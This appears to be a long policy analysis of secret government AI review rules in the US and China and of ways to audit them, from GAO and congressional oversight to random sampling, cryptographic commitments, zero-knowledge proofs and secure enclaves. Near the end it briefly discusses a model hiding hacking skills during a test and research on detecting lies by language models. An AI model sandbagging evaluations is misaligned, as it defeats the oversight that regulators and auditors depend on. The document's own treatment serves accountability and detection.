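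The last test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge applications.

These figures are much more specific than anything the US government has published about its review. But the company writes its own test questions, and officials then test the model with questions they don't publish. If the officials' questions were as hard as the company's, a model that answered 91.5 percent acceptably in the long run would pass a new test of 1,000 questions about 95 percent of the time. Unexpected questions are therefore a bigger risk to a well-prepared company than bad luck.

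The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that CAC officials had visited companies to test their models. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time without getting a clear reason. It asked other companies for advice, adjusted its model and passed on the second attempt, after several months. This is one unnamed person's account, but it shows how a company that knows the pass rate may still not learn why it failed.

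### Private instructions about chips

The Chinese government has also reportedly told AI companies which chips to buy, but little about this is public. On 31 July 2025 the CAC announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In the announcement, the CAC did not tell Chinese companies to stop buying the chip.

Everything more specific comes from press reports based on unnamed sources. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed, which supports the report but does not confirm what the companies had been told. In November, Reuters reported that officials had ordered data centres with state funding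 to use only Chinese chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30 percent complete.

Several news organisations have published similar accounts, so officials very likely gave some such instructions. The exact terms of the instructions are much less certain. A reporter may hear that officials "urged" a company to avoid a chip when the company understood this as a ban, or the other way round. The instructions may also have changed since, because both governments have repeatedly revised their policies on chip sales.

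Restrictions on copying may explain why so few documents leak. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Document 79, a 2022 order for Chinese state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. Officials reportedly showed it to executives but didn't let them make copies. American AI companies later had to work from memory in a similar way.

A company that receives such an instruction may not know its legal basis. A rival may not know the instruction exists, and could order chips that officials have told other companies to avoid. Citizens can look up whether a chatbot is registered, but the CAC does not publish the applications it rejects.

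### Appeals in China

Under Chinese law, a company can challenge an agency's decision by asking for administrative reconsideration, usually by a higher authority, or by suing the agency under the Administrative Litigation Law. A court can also review some of the lower-level policy documents behind the decision, but not national regulations or acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. Citizens can request government information, but agencies can refuse if it is a state secret.

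These rights are hard to use against a private instruction. A company instructed by phone has no document to show a judge, and officials can say they only gave advice. An application that officials leave pending raises a similar problem, although the law allows suits over an agency's failure to act. A company that sued would also need the same regulator to accept its next model. No Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have gone to court over a rejected filing or an instruction about chips.

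Formal state secrets, unlike spoken instructions that nobody has classified, have time limits. These are normally ten, twenty or thirty years, depending on the level of secrecy, and officials can extend them.

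## How a secret requirement can be audited

When outsiders can't read a requirement, someone they trust may be able to read and check it for them. An auditor of the American review framework, for example, would need to check whether the rule exists and has a legal basis, whether officials apply it equally to every developer, and whether the benchmark measures hacking ability.

Confirming that the rule exists may be hard, because companies are reportedly working from memory and the government's index in the Protect Democracy lawsuit lists no finished legal opinion on the framework. An auditor would ask for the text in force on the day of each decision, the name of the official who approved it and the statute that allows it. The auditor could then report that no such statute exists, or that the legal memo describes a different programme from the one officials are running. Only a court can settle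 whether the memo is legally correct, ideally after hearing from an outside advocate as well as the government.

To check for equal treatment, the auditor would look for models that got nearly the same score but different decisions. The auditor could also test the reviewers by submitting the same model twice under different names, much as mock attackers test the guards at nuclear plants.

The benchmark should give the same model about the same score each time. Officials should give every model the same tools and the same number of attempts, because a model with a hundred attempts at a problem will look much better than one with a single attempt. Running the benchmark on older models would also help. If the models that have found the most real software flaws don't get the highest scores, the benchmark is probably measuring something else.

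How much access an auditor needs depends on what they are checking. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors. They varied the networks' size, the number of queries the networks could send to a model, and how much access they had to its inner layers. More queries and larger networks helped most in estimating whether a model treated two groups of people differently. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive in catching a developer that had substituted the model's answer to a different question. In detecting lies by four large language models, access to a single inner layer gave most of the benefit.

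The first two experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. The results suggest that an auditor comparing officials' decisions mainly needs many records, while an auditor who suspects that a developer has submitted a doctored model needs to examine the model's internals.

### Who can read the secret rule

Four kinds of auditor could examine a secret requirement in the United States:

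| Auditor | What it can read | Whom it tells | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Almost all of its own agency's records, including classified ones | The agency's head and Congress, and the public where possible | Documents from companies, by subpoena |
| Government Accountability Office | Most agency records, except some intelligence files | Congress, and usually the public | Agency records, by lawsuit, with exceptions |
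| Congressional committee | Company files, and whatever it can get from the executive | Other members, and the public if the material is unclassified | Documents and testimony, by subpoena |
| Cleared private auditor | Whatever its contract and clearance allow | Its client | Nothing beyond the contract |

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine, so they know where to look. But the heads of the three departments responsible for the framework can stop an inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds, though Congress must then receive an explanation. The Office of the National Cyber Director received the developers' customer lists, and it is part of the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general. If senior officials from the AI testing center move to the White House, as reported, the Commerce Department's inspector general may also be unable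 to examine some of their work.

A president can also fire inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later held that he had broken the law by not giving Congress thirty days' notice and his reasons, but she did not reinstate them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so a department head can't call off its audits. Its 2006 audit of the nuclear design basis threat is a good model, because GAO reported publicly on the industry's influence without revealing how many attackers a plant must be able to defeat.

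GAO can sue an agency for records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence, which could cover much of the NSA's work. In 2002 it sued for the names of people who had met with Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a dispute similar to the one over trusted partners. The judge dismissed the case, ruling that the head of GAO had no standing to sue. Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue in 2017, but GAO also needs someone to ask for an audit. In 2008 the head of GAO told senators that the agency still had an office at the NSA but did not use it because it received no requests.

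Such requests may soon be more common. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It is less clear who will lead the work. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

A congressional committee can issue a subpoena without the president's signature, but enforcing one against the executive can take years. In 2011 a House committee demanded Justice Department documents about a failed gun-tracking operation, and the House did not settle the resulting lawsuit until 2019. Subpoenas to developers may work faster because the companies should have their own copies of the e-mails about trusted partners and can't claim executive privilege. Officials may still object to the release of anything classified.

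Members of Congress can read classified material without a security clearance, but their staff need one. The House and Senate intelligence committees can also vote to publish classified material. If the president objects within five days, the full chamber can decide whether to publish it. The House committee used this procedure in 2018 to release a memo about the surveillance of Carter Page, and President Trump agreed.

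Private auditors with security clearances could do the technical work that congressional staff can't. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

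However, the centres in this proposal already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor that embarrassed its main customer might worry about losing its next contract. It would be more independent if it also reported directly to a congressional committee.

### Audits of the companies

Most American plans for AI audits cover the developers rather than the government. On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that set the December deadline for hiring outside auditors. Each auditor is to report to an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

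The auditor's task is quite narrow. According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls could pass, as long as they worked as the company intended. The companies are to write the common standards themselves, at regular meetings.

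Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who may do this work would probably help her business, but the question is reasonable. In response to this problem, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American companies' accounts. The government would approve its standards.

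Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which they consider the best of current practice. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. A clean report from one of the Accord's auditors would therefore not rule out that the company had misled the auditor.

State law may go further than the Accord. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before Trump signed the June order. The bill requires independent third-party audits, which IAPP's *A View from DC* describes as the main difference from similar laws in California and New York.

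In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would expand the same idea. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four other House members on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and give larger companies more duties. A company with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to check that it follows the framework. The company would pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. The company would then publish a redacted version of the audit report, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

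Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization could see unredacted records at any time, and would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risks enough for a model's benefits to outweigh them. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

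Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a good reason to look hard for problems. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable flaw to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

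The licensing official would be a new under secretary chosen by the Commerce Secretary. An earlier draft gave the job to the director of the AI testing center, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In both versions, the official would work in the department that sent the June letter to Anthropic. As a partial safeguard, GAO would report to Congress every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

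None of these audits would examine the NSA's benchmark or the choice of trusted partners, but the FRONTIER Act would limit one kind of government secrecy. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer could get a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

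The bill would bar federal officials from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way. It might not have stopped the letter to Anthropic, because Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military intelligence services using the models, and he could argue that this was a different ground.

The bill would also override state audit requirements such as the one in Illinois. In November Trahan was reworking it to override only weaker state laws. She also planned to add audits of AI systems that help build new models, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to pass a version over the president's veto.

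### The dispute over publishing results

An auditor's findings may also become secret. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices might take trade secrets to competitors.

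Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but did not want approval over whole reports. Evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

The companies have reason for concern, since an evaluator may learn how a competitor trains its models. But a description of how a company trained a model may also explain why the model is dangerous. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was an early test of these arrangements. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions that the two sides had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already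 public. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements on better terms with four assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee that it can't establish independently, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing it, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

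In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they were getting less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

Apollo's terms would also suit an auditor of a secret government requirement. The auditor could publish a report with the classified parts removed and say which conclusions readers couldn't check as a result. If officials refused to confirm a fact, the auditor could report the refusal. Such a statement in the Justice Department's early audits of section 215 might at least have prompted questions about what officials had removed.

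### Checking a sample of decisions

An auditor may not have time to check everything, because verifying one designation properly might require running the classified benchmark again, which could take days. The auditor could instead check some decisions at random.

Suppose officials have made 30 decisions about whether a model is covered, 3 of them are wrong, and the auditor picks 10. The auditor leaves out 20 of the 30 files, so the chance of missing the first wrong decision is 20/30. If the auditor misses it, the chance of missing the second is 19/29, and then 18/28 for the third. The probability of finding at least one is therefore:

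1 − (20 × 19 × 18) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 0.72

If three of 30 decisions were wrong, an auditor who checked 10 at random would have a 72 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The auditor would have to check 19 decisions to raise that chance above 95 percent. If only one decision was wrong, a sample of 10 would find it a third of the time.

A sample with no errors is weak evidence. Even if 6 of the 30 decisions were wrong, the auditor would still find no errors in about 6.5 percent of samples of 10. A single wrong decision may also be very serious if officials made it to help a friend or punish a critic. The auditor should therefore deliberately add some files to the sample, such as close calls and decisions about companies in a dispute with the government.

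The calculation works only if the auditor chooses the files at random from a complete list. If officials pick the 10 files, they can leave out the bad ones. The list must also include models that officials decided not to designate, since they might favour a company by leaving it alone. Even then, the sample can't reveal decisions that nobody recorded.

### Proving that a secret text is unchanged

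Cryptography can help with incomplete or altered records. The idea comes mainly from *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), in which Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues designed a system for sealed surveillance orders in US federal courts. In it, judges, law enforcement agencies and technology companies each publish a code for every secret step they take. They can then prove that the steps match, for example that an agency's demand to a company agrees with a judge's order. The courts can also calculate national totals together without any court revealing its own figures. Two of the team, Park and Shafi Goldwasser, had proposed a related method in 2017 for cases in which the law itself is secret.

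The simplest part of the system is a cryptographic commitment. An agency could use one for its threshold document as follows:

1. It writes the document and generates a long random number.
2. It puts the two together through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code.
3. It publishes the code, perhaps in the Federal Register.
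4. Later, it shows the document and the random number to an auditor or a judge, who repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match.

The random number prevents guessing. If the document contained only a whole-number pass mark between 0 and 100, anyone could calculate all 101 possible codes and see which one matched. With a random number of 256 binary digits, nobody could try all the combinations.

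Publishing a code for the framework's text would help companies that are working from memory. If a developer suspected that officials had changed the framework since August, a cleared auditor could check the current text against the code published at the time. An agency could also publish a code for each decision on the day of the decision, so that officials could not quietly remove a file before the auditor chose a sample.

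A commitment has several limits. An agency could publish codes for two different texts and later show the auditor whichever was more convenient, so it should use a single numbered public list. It could also refuse to reveal the text, or leave a decision off the list. Frankle and colleagues have several parties keep records to guard against such omissions. If a developer published its own code for each letter it received from the government, a missing entry on the government's list would be easier to notice. Finally, a matching code shows only that the text is the same, not that the threshold it sets is lawful or sensible.

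### Proofs about hidden scores

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. An agency could use one to prove that a model's score passed a hidden threshold.

In one common method, the agency commits to a number x by publishing gˣhʳ, where r is a random number and g and h are public values. The calculation uses arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to x. The agency publishes one commitment for the threshold t and one for the score s. Anyone can then divide the second by the first to get a commitment to the margin, s − t, without learning either number.

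The agency still has to prove that the margin isn't negative, which it does by proving that the margin can be written with seven binary digits, enough for any number up to 127. For example, if the score is 71 and the threshold is 60, the margin is 11, or 0001011. A negative margin would wrap round to a number too large for seven digits, so the agency could not complete the proof. The agency can show that it held every developer to the same threshold by using the same threshold commitment every time.

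The proof does not hide the threshold very well from developers who know their own scores. If a model with a score of 58 isn't covered and one with 63 is, two developers who share these results know that the threshold is between 59 and 63.

It also doesn't show that the score is real. To prove that, the agency or the developer would have to prove each step of the model's calculations, which is far more work. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to fifteen minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are probably much larger, and a hacking test may need thousands of runs. Even a proof of the score would not show that the test measured anything useful, or that officials had the legal power to set a threshold.

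### Running a secret test on a secret model

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip. It encrypts the data it processes so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read that data. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, and outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's records.

This could solve a problem with the thirty-day review, in which developers must trust the government with unreleased models and the government doesn't want developers to see its test. The two sides would agree on a program that runs the test and outputs only the score. After each side checked the chip's signed statement, the developer would send its encrypted model and the NSA would send the questions. Neither would see the other's secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes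 a similar use of hardware, in which an auditor evaluates a model without direct access to its weights.

They also warn that such hardware has to resist physical attacks, possibly by governments. This is currently a serious weakness. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. The researchers extracted keys that let them forge the signed statements of Intel and AMD enclaves. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so neither side would want the other to host it. The NSA might also refuse to put classified questions on any computer outside a government building.

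Running a test in an enclave doesn't prove that the developer submitted the model it later released. Before the test, the developer could publish a commitment to the model's weights, which is a short code computed from them, and an auditor could later check it against the released version. But developers often adjust a model right up to its launch, and any change to the weights would produce a different code. The auditor would then have to judge whether the change mattered. The enclave also runs whatever test it receives, so a badly designed benchmark will still produce an unreliable score.

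### What the government could publish

Auditors would have less to do if the government kept less of the framework secret. De Mooy proposes that it publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides, but keep the test methods classified. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. A review could end in release, release with conditions, limited release, a fixed delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law.

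There is very little reason to keep the deadlines secret. They contain no information about hacking, and a developer can't cheat by knowing how long a review lasts. De Mooy's default to release carries a risk, because a dangerous model might come out while officials are still testing it. But officials who found something alarming could still use another power and explain which one. The written reasons De Mooy wants for each decision need more care, since they may describe an unrepaired flaw. Officials could usually describe the type of danger without giving the method.

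The objection to publishing the threshold is that developers would game it, and this is true of thresholds based on computing power. A company can arrange its training to stay just under the threshold, and better algorithms let it train a more capable model with the same computing power.

A published pass mark on a secret test is harder to game. If the mark is 60 percent and a developer weakens its model's hacking skills until the model scores 55, the rule has achieved much of its purpose. The main danger is a model that keeps the skills but hides them during the test. Keeping the mark secret gives little protection against this, because a developer that wanted to avoid a review would aim for the lowest score it could get. Auditors would do better to examine the model's internals, or to train it a little further and see whether the skills come back. Publishing the mark carries some risk,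 because a spy would learn that every covered model was at least that capable, but the spy could learn much the same from the list of covered models or from the developer's own advertising.

The choice of trusted partners is easier to open to outside scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish selection criteria based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified and complain if officials had chosen a similar company instead. The partners' names could stay secret, and an auditor with a security clearance could check the list against the criteria.

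De Mooy also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. With so few frontier developers, readers could probably work out which company some of the figures referred to. That seems a minor drawback, given that Altman himself told an interviewer about the review of Astra. If officials failed to publish the figures, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. If they kept failing, the framework would expire unless Congress renewed it.
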